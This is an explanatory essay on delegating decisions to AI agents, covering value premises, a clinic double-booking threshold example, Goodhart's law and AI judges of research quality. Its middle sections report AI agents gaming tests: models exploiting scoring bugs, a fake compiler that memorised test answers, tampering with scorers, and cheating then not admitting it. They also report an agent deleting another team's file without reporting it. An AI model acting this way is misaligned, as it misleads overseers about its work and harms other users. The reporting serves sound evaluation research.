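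In his commentary for the 1997 edition, Simon compares a decision to a manufactured product. Different specialists make the components, which are the decision's premises, and somebody assembles them. When a company launches a product, for example, marketing staff may estimate demand and lawyers may warn about patents. The unit to assign is therefore the premise, and a single decision can draw on premises from a dozen people. *Simon and Knight* (Spender, 2024) opens with a later statement of the same idea, that reasoning can begin only after somebody has supplied the "should's" and "is's".

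For the calendar service, an agent could supply the service's price and failure rate and estimate how long a replacement would take to write. The manager would say how bad an hour without bookings is and whether she minds another company holding patients' names. Neither would make the decision alone, and it would not matter whether the decision is a "what" or a "how".

According to *The Incorporation and Reduction of Value Judgements in Systems*, a value judgment can also become a factual statement within a system if the underlying norm lies outside that system. If the clinic's doctors have agreed on what counts as urgent, for example, their choice is still a value judgment, but a program that sorts requests takes it as given, just as Simon's fire chief takes the protection of buildings as given.

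Simon's reply counters the claim that mixed decisions can't be divided, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will divide them. Somebody has to notice that a decision contains a value premise and ask the right person for it, which is much easier for a decision about a new street than for one made in line 400 of a program.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even the factual part may depend on values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists have to make value judgments to accept or reject a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist needs very strong evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the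 risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Statisticians make this choice openly when they set a significance level. At the 5% level, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of announcing an effect where there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists, who built the first atomic bomb, needed to be that the explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

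The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions, so no single standard of evidence suits them all. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 20%, which raises the same question about evidence again.

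Rudner's answer is only partly right. A forecaster can say "about 20%" and act on that figure without accepting that it is exactly right, and can also say how uncertain it is. But Rudner is right that somebody must decide when to stop collecting data, and that this decision depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

Values can enter even earlier, when scientists classify borderline evidence. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) gives the example of tissue from laboratory rats that one pathologist calls cancerous and another doesn't. The clinic's records contain borderline cases too. If the agent counts everyone who arrives 20 minutes late as having missed the appointment, the model will predict more absences and the program will double-book more. Some latecomers will then find another patient in their place. The definition of a missed appointment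 therefore favours some patients over others, even though the probabilities based on it were supposed to be value-free.

### The threshold in the booking program

Double-booking shows how much a small technical setting can involve. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of not turning up, a filled slot is worth 100 to the clinic, and making a patient wait counts as a loss of *w*. The program can book a second patient, who we assume always comes, into the same slot. If the first patient doesn't come, the clinic fills a slot that would have been empty, but if both come, one of them has to wait.

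- Expected gain from double-booking: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- Expected cost of double-booking: 0.8 × *w*

Double-booking is worthwhile only if 20 is more than 0.8*w*, which means *w* must be below 25. The 20% is a factual premise that attendance records can support or correct, but those records don't contain *w*.

Most programs wouldn't mention *w* at all. They would have a threshold and double-book any patient whose chance of staying away is above it. For a patient with a chance *p* of not turning up, double-booking pays if *p* × 100 is more than (1 − *p*) × *w*, which gives:

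threshold = *w* / (100 + *w*)

| Cost of making a patient wait (*w*) | Double-book if the chance of absence is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 25 | 20% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |

The formula also works backwards, from a threshold to the trade-off it implies. Many programs that sort cases into two groups use a threshold of 50% unless someone changes it. An agent that keeps this default gives the harm of making one patient wait the same weight as the benefit of filling one slot. The agent may not hold that view, and the manager may not know that the setting exists.

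Ordinary checks won't reveal the problem. A test suite can confirm that the program double-books at 51% and not at 49%. An accuracy test would even favour the 50% threshold, because with reliable probabilities that threshold gives the fewest wrong guesses about who will come. But an accuracy test counts both kinds of wrong guess as equally bad. If *w* is really 25, double-booking a patient with a 40% chance of staying away would gain the clinic 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 25 = 25 on average, and the 50% threshold prevents it.

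The same example supports Rudner's point about evidence. Suppose the 20% is uncertain, and the true figure for this group of patients is equally likely to be 15% or 25%:

| | Gain if the true figure is 15% | Gain if the true figure is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| *w* = 10 | 6.5 | 17.5 |
| *w* = 20 | −2 | 10 |

If *w* is 10, the clinic should double-book either way, and more data wouldn't change the decision. If *w* is 20, double-booking without more data gains (−2 + 10) / 2 = 4 per slot on average. A clinic that knew the true figure would double-book only at 25% and gain 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Finding out is worth the difference of 1 per slot, or 5,000 over 5,000 slots, which is as much as filling 50 empty slots. An agent can't tell whether it has enough data without some view of what patients' time is worth.

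Jeffrey's division of labour still works reasonably well here. The agent can estimate *p*, let the manager set *w*, and calculate the threshold from both. A problem arises when one part of the program passes on only the label "likely to miss appointment", because whoever chose the cut-off for that label has already chosen a value of *w* for everyone who uses it.

### Handing over only the "how"

Some execution choices do contain no value premise worth worrying about. If one option is at least as good as another on every count that anyone cares about, and better on some, the choice needs no weights. A database index that makes searches faster and adds a thousandth of a second to each booking comes close enough. A value premise enters when the options are better for different people, or better in different ways, and informed people could disagree about which matters more. Many ordinary programming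 choices are like that:

| Execution choice | Technical reason | What it also decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a slot for five minutes while a patient fills in the form | Prevents clashes | How much slow typists matter compared with others looking for a slot |
| Try to send each reminder only once | Keeps the program simple | Whether the clinic or the patient bears the risk of a failed message |
| Delete appointment records after a year | Saves storage | How much patients' privacy matters compared with better predictions |
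| Round every appointment up to 15 minutes | Fits the calendar service | Whether shorter queues matter more than unhurried consultations |

Anthropic's study of coding sessions doesn't show how many of Claude's execution decisions were like these.

The manager can rule out some bad choices in advance by stating constraints. Feather's group designed a specification language called Gist with this in mind. A specifier could ask for a message to go "by any route which will deliver it", which leaves the method open, and add that nobody should ever receive more than one copy. The manager could similarly allow double-booking as long as it never keeps anyone waiting for more than 20 minutes. She can set that limit without deciding how bad waiting is compared with an empty slot. But because the limit is strict, the program will leave any number of slots empty to keep one patient from waiting 21 minutes.

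Written constraints can also contain mistakes. Feather reports that formal specifications in Gist were hard to understand, even though the language imitated everyday English. Swartout built a tool that paraphrased the specifications in English, and it helped experienced users find mistakes they had missed in the originals. An agent can now do this easily by restating a request and listing the assumptions it plans to make.

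A coding agent can also ask the user what they want. The evidence on whether agents do so is mixed, and much of it comes from models that are now old. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2025) made programming problems ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete, and found that most of the models tested usually wrote code instead of asking a question. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya et al., 2025) removed details from real bug reports and gave agents a simulated user who knew the missing information. The agents did much better when they could ask, but they rarely asked without encouragement and had trouble telling vague requests from complete ones.

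More recent agents seem to stop and ask more readily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Its most common reason for pausing was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This is encouraging because it means users do get to make some of the choices about means. These findings don't show how many choices with a value premise the agent made without asking.

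The benchmarks also test an easier skill than the clinic needs. Their simulated users already have the answer, because the researchers removed it from a complete description. A real manager may not have a value of *w* to give. The agent will also ask about *w* only if it sees the threshold as more than a technical setting. But it shouldn't ask about everything. If every plausible value of *w* is below 25, asking would waste the manager's time, because the answer wouldn't change what the program does with a patient who has a 20% chance of not showing up.

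A prototype, a quick and rough version of the program, can help a person who has no ready answer. Feather recommends prototypes so that users can find out whether the specified system is the one they need. Berry and Wing (1984) suggest that teams succeed whether they start with a specification or a prototype, because either way the final implementation is the second time they think carefully about the problem. Prototypes used to be so expensive that a small clinic would get one at most, but an agent can make several in an afternoon.

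Suppose the agent runs 1,000 past appointments through different versions of the double-booking rule. Of the patients, 500 had a 5% chance of staying away, 300 had a 15% chance and 200 had a 40% chance. The agent shows the manager the first three columns of this table and keeps the last to itself:

| Whom the program double-books | Empty slots filled | Patients kept waiting | Value of *w* that makes this the best rule |
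|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 150 | 850 | Below 5.3 |
| Patients with a 15% or 40% chance | 125 | 375 | 5.3 to 17.6 |
| Patients with a 40% chance | 80 | 120 | 17.6 to 66.7 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | Above 66.7 |

The manager may not know what a patient's wait is worth, but she can probably say whether filling 45 more slots justifies keeping 255 more people waiting. If she says no and picks the third rule, her choice implies that *w* is between 17.6 and 66.7. The agent can then set the threshold for next month's patients, and she can revise her choice after she sees the waiting room.

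## What is lost when a goal is turned into a measurable target?

When the manager picks a double-booking rule from a table, she applies her own sense of what matters, and the agent has to ask her again whenever the options change. If she instead gives the agent a number to improve, such as the share of patients who get an appointment within two days, it can compare thousands of schedules overnight without asking her. She can also see next month how well it did. Organisations turn subjective goals into measurable targets largely because a decision with a score is much easier to delegate. Universities use citation counts and journal rank because good ideas are hard to recognise, and companies treat sales as a sign of what people want.

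A measurable target is a proxy for what somebody wants. In the early 2000s the British government set a target that patients in England should be able to see a family doctor within 48 hours. Some practices met it by refusing to book appointments further ahead, as a voter told a surprised Tony Blair on television in 2005. People who wanted an appointment for the following week had to ring again nearer the time.

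The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975. Some measures of the money supply had moved in step with the economy, but the relationship tended to break down once central banks used it to set policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That is a little too strong, because a flawed measure can still lead to better choices than no measure.

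### The best of a hundred

Even without any gaming, choosing the option with the highest score leads to disappointment. Suppose the agent designs 100 versions of the clinic's booking page and tries each on simulated patients, who don't behave quite like real ones:

score = true quality + error

Suppose also that quality and error are independent and follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected result of picking the top page follows in three steps:

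1. The variances of independent quantities add up. The scores therefore have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5.
3. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of a page's score is quality and half is error. The winning page is therefore worth about 1.8.

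Choosing by score helped, since a page picked at random would be worth 0. But the chosen page is only half as good as its score, and a clinic that could observe quality directly would have found one worth 2.5. Although none of the errors was biased in advance, a page with an error that raises its score is more likely to come first. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this the "regressional" form of the law.

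The errors can also be rare but very large. Suppose one page in 100 has a fault that the simulation wrongly records as an instant booking. These pages get enormous scores, although real patients find them no better than average.

| Pages tested | Average top score without the fault | Expected quality of the winner without the fault | Expected quality of the winner if one page in 100 has the fault |
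|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

When a score has only ordinary errors, testing more pages still improves the choice on average, even though the gap between score and quality widens. But more testing makes the choice worse if the score has the fault, because a search of ten pages will probably miss it and a search of 1,000 will almost certainly find it. A score that works well for a person comparing ten options may therefore fail when an agent compares a thousand.

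### Work that nobody measures

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. The worker will do some work without extra reward, and putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another.

Suppose a receptionist divides her day between answering calls, which the clinic can count, and solving callers' problems, which it can't. Answering a call is useless if nobody helps the caller, so let the value of her day be the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. On a fixed wage, she works eight hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so she splits them evenly, as the clinic asks. Her day is worth 4 × 4 = 16. With a bonus for every call, she works ten hours but spends nine of them answering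 calls, so her day is worth 9 × 1 = 9. The clinic is worse off, even though she works longer and answers more than twice as many calls.

Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when a good measure of one task exists. Another solution is to group the measurable tasks into one job with strong rewards and the rest into another with weak rewards. In the common view of AI, agents similarly make the checkable decisions and people make the others. This division works only where the tasks can be separated, but many choices about how to build something also involve deciding what somebody wants.

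Training by reward can have a similar effect on an AI agent, even though the agent doesn't get tired or want a bonus. If tests supply the whole reward, a program with clear documentation gets no more reward than one without it, so training does nothing to preserve any habit of documenting that the model learned from human code. If the developer also rewards short answers, the documented program gets less.

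### Instructions with gaps

Employers have never been able to write down everything they want. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties should do in every situation. People leave gaps because they can't foresee every case, because longer contracts cost more to write, and because a court couldn't verify some of what they care about.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the objectives people give AI are incomplete in the same way contracts are. In one of their examples, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The reward doesn't mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker's contract wouldn't mention the vase either, but the worker would walk around it.

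Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that human contracts work because law, custom and social norms support them. Courts add terms the parties didn't write, such as a duty of good faith. Trade customs settle what counts as normal, and people who break social norms lose their reputation. A worker who meets an unexpected case can usually guess what the employer, or a neutral outsider, would think of each option. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps in this way.

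Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms from text, so ignorance of them explains less than it did in 2019. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models disavowed such cheating, so they could tell that users wouldn't want it, but they didn't use that knowledge to fill the gap.

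A recent test had a result much like the broken vase. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache (a store of reusable program parts) that several teams shared. The agent freed up the space but deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report.

Agents can also miss an unwritten requirement while doing careful work. *sudo L7* (2026) tests whether coding agents can act like staff engineers, who are senior engineers with wide responsibility. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 built a system for splitting donations, with 267 passing tests, although the software already had that feature. It should have pointed this out and asked what the user needed. No agent passed much more than half of its attempts on the benchmark, and 13 of the 19 models passed fewer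 than one in five.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is well suited to measuring the gap between a target and a goal, because researchers can run automatic tests on code and have an experienced reviewer judge the same code. METR has made this comparison twice.

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its results by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's shared code. Eleven of the 15 had failed the tests, so only the other four show what passing the tests left out. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules or had similar faults, and one didn't work properly. The reviewers guessed that each would take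 about 26 minutes to repair, whereas the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do a task from scratch.

The agent neglected the kind of work that the tests didn't cover. But those faults were about as common in the results that failed the tests as in those that passed, so four cases can't show that it gave up quality to get a better score.

METR (2026) ran a larger comparison with better judges, four maintainers from the widely used Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark made from real problems in open-source software.

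Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR scaled its results so that 68% counts as 100%, and a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets 50%. On this scale, the models' scores from maintainers were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

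The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting such changes. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem. The last group shows that tests can be a poor measure even of whether code works.

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. Its main advance over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, which the benchmark doesn't score, so a gap of this kind can shrink. METR found weak signs that maintainers' ratings were improving more slowly than test scores, but among models that were the best available at release, the difference could easily be due to chance.

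Larger programs leave more room between the target and the goal. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 big jobs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of each feature alone. Hidden tests then used the features together, as real users would, without adding any requirement that wasn't in the specification. The measure is simple:

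gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. On jobs of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. On jobs of over 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably help, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. The booking pages in the table above show one way such a gap can arise.

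Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The term clearly fits one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" (a program that translates code for a machine to run), which only looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. But the gap measures how far the visible tests overstate quality, so it also includes honest mistakes, such as two features that work separately but fail together.

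### How often do current agents game their tests?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a more direct measurement of gaming. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, as Faisal explains. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives results for several more of the 20 models:

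| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates depend on how tempting the scenarios are, so a clinic can't use them to predict how often an agent will cheat on the clinic's work. But all the models faced the same scenarios, and their rates differed enormously. The amount of gaming therefore depends a great deal on which model is used.

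In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found less variation on cybersecurity tasks. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes, and *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Models often failed to admit to cheating when questioned afterwards. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. It warns that the behaviour could mislead users most where success is hard to verify.

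### Improving the target

People can respond to a bad proxy by building a better one. For the benchmark FrontierCode, the software company Cognition asked maintainers of open-source projects to turn their own standards for accepting a change into grading criteria. These cover speed, scope and readability as well as whether the code works. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that each task took more than 40 hours. If a review takes 20 minutes, a maintainer could do 120 in that time, so written criteria save time only if people use them very often.

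Agents can't yet do much of this work alone. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked them to write tests from a specification, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 55.5%. Spending more money on each attempt brought only small gains.

Improving a test sometimes means making it more lenient. OpenAI points out that the tests in coding benchmarks are often based on one human solution and can reject other valid ones. METR found little sign of this in its comparison, where maintainers would have accepted a change that the tests rejected in only one of 27 cases. OpenAI adds that more capable models make flaws in tests easier to find.

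Combining several measures also helps if their errors differ. If the agent averages four scores for each booking page and their errors are independent, the variance of the error falls from 1 to 0.25. The best of 100 pages is then worth about 2.2 instead of 1.8. If all four scores come from the same simulated patients, they share much of their error and the gain is smaller. To keep the agent from neglecting one task, the clinic can multiply scores instead of adding them, much as Chen and colleagues did with their geometric mean.

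A person can also check a sample of the work. Suppose the manager judges booking pages perfectly but has time to look at only five:

| How the clinic chooses | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| Manager picks the best of five random pages | 1.2 |
| Agent picks the page with the top score out of 100 | 1.8 |
| Agent picks the top five out of 100, and the manager picks the best of those | About 2.3 |
| Manager judges all 100 pages | 2.5 |

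Reviewing five well-chosen pages gives the manager most of the benefit of reviewing them all. It also gives some protection against the fault that the simulation wrongly counts as an instant booking. Out of 100 pages, about one will have the fault, and she can reject it and pick another. Out of 1,000 pages, about ten will have it, and all five pages she reviews will usually be among them. She then has no good page to choose, but she learns that the simulation needs fixing.

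To find out how often an agent games its target, she should check random results instead of the best ones. If Gray Swan's rates applied at the clinic, she would need three random checks to have a 95% chance of catching Gemini 3.8 Flash at least once, and about 370 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Random checks reveal common faults well, but a rare fault that does serious harm needs another safeguard, such as a limit on what the agent may change.

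### When is a proxy good enough to delegate on?

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the alternative. A manager with perfect judgment but no time chooses worse booking pages than an agent guided by a mediocre score. Human judgment is also less consistent than people tend to assume. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes their projects had already merged. Schools, hospitals and sales departments have used imperfect targets for generations. They get by partly because staff do many things that no target covers, and because people usually complain when a target produces absurd results.

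The clinic can reasonably let the agent decide using a proxy score if the real differences between the options are large compared with the score's errors, and if the agent can't easily cause those errors itself. The second condition becomes harder to meet as the agent gets more attempts. It also matters whether improving the score would harm something the score leaves out. A faster database index hardly affects anything else the clinic cares about, so search time is a good enough target. The number of calls answered is a bad target because the quickest way to raise it is to help each caller less.

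Mistakes matter less if they show up soon and the clinic can undo them. If patients dislike a new booking page, they will complain within days, and the clinic can restore the old page within minutes. But if the clinic deletes old patient records to meet a storage target, it may not notice the harm until a doctor needs one. When a mistake would be permanent, the clinic needs a much better proxy or a person who approves each case. Whether it can afford that person depends on how much the checking costs.

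The 48-hour target did badly on several of these points. Practices controlled how they met it, and it didn't cover patients who wanted a later date. The manager could still give an agent that target if she also measured how many patients get the day they asked for and read a few complaints each week. She would have to keep reading them even after both numbers looked good, because the next thing to get worse may be something neither number measures.

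## Can AI learn to judge which ideas are worth pursuing?

The clinic can measure a booking page only after somebody has built it. The manager often has to choose earlier, from a list of twenty possible improvements with enough money for two. Choosing well at this stage takes taste, the ability to tell, before results are in, which ideas or designs are worth pursuing. AI makes this choice more pressing because it makes ideas easier to produce. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

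Most of the evidence comes from scientific research, because scientists leave public records of which ideas they published and built on. It covers three abilities that a human or AI judge may have: forecasting which ideas will succeed, agreeing with experts about which are good, and picking the ones that a particular researcher would want to work on. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee the others. Experts may agree that an idea is good and it may later fail, and a researcher may have good reasons to prefer a problem even if few people will ever cite the work.

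### Rewards without a verifier

No program can check whether an idea is worth pursuing, so training a model to make this judgment requires another source of reward. One option is a rubric, a list of qualities that a language model scores in each answer. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help train a model that proposes research ideas. A separate model gives each idea 0 to 4 points for each of faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and the reward falls by 0.25 for each point below 4. An idea that scores 4, 2, 3, 3 and 4 loses 1 point of reward. A rubric is cheap and easy to change, but listing significance in it doesn't specify which ideas are significant, so the scores are only as good as the scoring model's existing judgment.

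A developer can collect examples of people's judgments instead of describing what makes an idea good. People look at pairs of ideas and say which is better, and a model learns to predict their choices. This learned judge can then compare new ideas as often as training requires. Most people find it easier to compare two ideas than to give one a mark out of ten. But experts' time is expensive, so these datasets are usually small.

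Records of past choices about research contain far more judgments than a developer could collect by asking experts directly. Editors have accepted and rejected papers for generations, and researchers who cite a paper usually found some use for it. A developer can treat these choices as expert judgments. However, the choices also reflect other influences, such as the authors' fame, and the records contain almost nothing about ideas that nobody pursued.

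### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) turned citation records into 720,341 comparisons. Each compares two papers from the same subfield and about the same date, one with at least eight more citations than the other. The gap also had to be at least 30% of the higher count, so papers with 40 and 30 citations wouldn't make a pair. Matching by subfield and date matters because older papers and papers in large fields collect more citations regardless of quality.

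The judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons in writing and picks one. It gets a reward of 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Developers use the same training method with programs, but with test suites instead of citation counts.

Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider citation gaps. They showed it each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it picked the more cited paper both times. Training raised the score of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7% to 82.7%. Part of that gain may come from more consistent answers, because a model that always picks the paper it sees first scores zero. The smallest model they trained scored 5% before training, far below the 50% expected from picking one paper in each pair at random and keeping that choice in both orders.

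GPT-5.4, a leading general model at the time, scored 81.6% without this training. The difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may also have learned from its training data which of the older papers became famous. So a fairly small model can learn to forecast citations, but a large one may already do it about as well.

The judge's skill carried over to newer papers and other measures of success. Training raised its accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which are newer than its training pairs. It also got better at telling which of two conference papers reviewers had scored higher, and which of two papers had attracted more attention online. Fame doesn't explain most of the improvement. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers in a pair had links to the same computer scientist or covered very similar topics.

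But an abstract usually includes the results, so the judge is predicting how researchers in the field will receive finished work. That is probably easier than judging an idea before anyone has tried it.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

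reward = number of ideas it beats / (number of ideas − 1)

In a set of eight ideas, an idea that beats six of the other seven gets 6/7, or about 0.86. This method doesn't require an absolute score for any idea.

A panel of three other language models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. When Tong and colleagues used the same small model as the judge without training it on citations, the resulting generator still won 73.0% of its comparisons, so training the judge on citations accounted for 8.5 points of the 31.5-point gain. No person judged the ideas or carried them out, so the experiment shows only that other language models rate them more highly.

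### A judge trained on journal rank

Citations take years to build up and depend partly on where a paper appeared. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) instead used an earlier decision, which journal accepted the paper. They reduced each paper to a short pitch that stated the research question and the theory behind it but left out methods, results and names. Judges then had to say which of four tiers of journal had published the paper, without knowing how the idea turned out.

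In management research, Gong and colleagues trained models on 4,479 pitches and tested them on 120 others, 30 from each tier. They also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 junior researchers, to rate the test pitches:

| Judge | Pitches in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| Average of 11 leading models | 31.1% |
| Average editor or board member | 36.2% |
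| Best leading model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best specially trained model | 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude ties, and the editors tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. In seven other social sciences, the best trained models' accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

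The untrained models are better than their scores in the table suggest. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% in the same tier. The untrained models did much better when they only had to say which of two pitches came from the higher-ranked journal. GPT-5.2 High was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%, which special training raised to 84.3%. So general models could already rank the ideas fairly well, and much of what training added was knowledge of where the field sets the boundaries between tiers. The editors might also have done better at comparing pairs, but only the models took that test.

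The trained models' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. On the tenth of pitches where their confidence was highest, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort submissions, so that reviewers can concentrate on the uncertain ones.

A model that learned to reason in writing before naming a tier reached only 40.3%. Gong and colleagues suggest that this kind of judgment is hard to put into words, so a model learns it better directly from examples. But Tong and colleagues' judge does well while reasoning in writing. It had about 160 times as many training examples and only two options to choose from, so the different results may have more to do with the task than with whether taste can be put into words.

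### Taste or knowledge of fashion?

Citations and journal rank both record the opinions of other researchers. A model that predicts these measures may have learned what makes an idea fruitful, or only what editors and readers currently like.

Some of what the models learned clearly applies only to a particular period and field. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 got 46.7% of the recent pitches right, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The older standards led it to put about 50% more pitches in the top tier than belonged there. Models trained on management research averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields. When Gong and colleagues cut each pitch down to a short statement of the idea, the larger of two models fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model must have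 relied heavily on framing that the short version left out.

Other results suggest that a judge can learn something more general than one field's fashions. When Tong and colleagues trained a judge only on computer science papers, its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%. Training on all fields raised it to 81.2%. So about two-fifths of the improvement in physics came without any physics papers in the training data, even though the two fields follow largely different fashions.

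Agreement between measures of success can't settle the question if the measures share a cause. Reviewers, editors and people who cite papers belong to the same community and read one another's work. A judge that predicts the decisions of all three groups may have learned that community's tastes very well. To separate merit from opinion, researchers need an outcome that doesn't depend on what the community thinks, such as whether a proposed method works when somebody tries it, and neither study has one.

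A funder who wants to support influential work can use a good forecast of influence, whatever the reasons behind it, but a hospital that wants a better treatment can't. A field's opinion is still some evidence of merit, because researchers tend to build on methods that work, so it is wrong to dismiss AI judges that predict it as followers of fashion. Their scores show how well they predict recognition, but nobody has measured how much of that ability comes from insight into the ideas themselves.

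### Sound, clear or important?

*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) tested which parts of a model's opinion of a finance paper predict the paper's success. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o three sentences of instructions and asked it to referee papers from leading finance meetings in 2024. It scored each paper for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (clarity of writing), and gave an overall mark. The researchers then waited two years to see which papers the three top finance journals published.

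GPT-4o had no special training for this task, but its overall mark predicted publication. A paper with a mark one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in a top journal, a rise from 6.5% to about 9.4%. The authors' reputation didn't explain the result, and the model's training data ended before the journals had published any of the papers.

Only the model's scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication. Its scores for originality and significance didn't, even when Lu and colleagues gave it a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance. GPT-5, a newer model, showed a similar pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that language models can check "whether research is right, but not whether it matters".

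That conclusion is too strong for the data. Only 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis reached a top journal, so the estimates are very uncertain. GPT-5's significance score had an estimated effect of 0.39, against 0.68 for its correctness score, but the sample is too small to show that the two really differ. The papers had also already passed a selection committee, which may have removed the obviously unimportant ones. The study found good evidence that GPT-5 can judge correctness and clarity, but not that it can judge importance.

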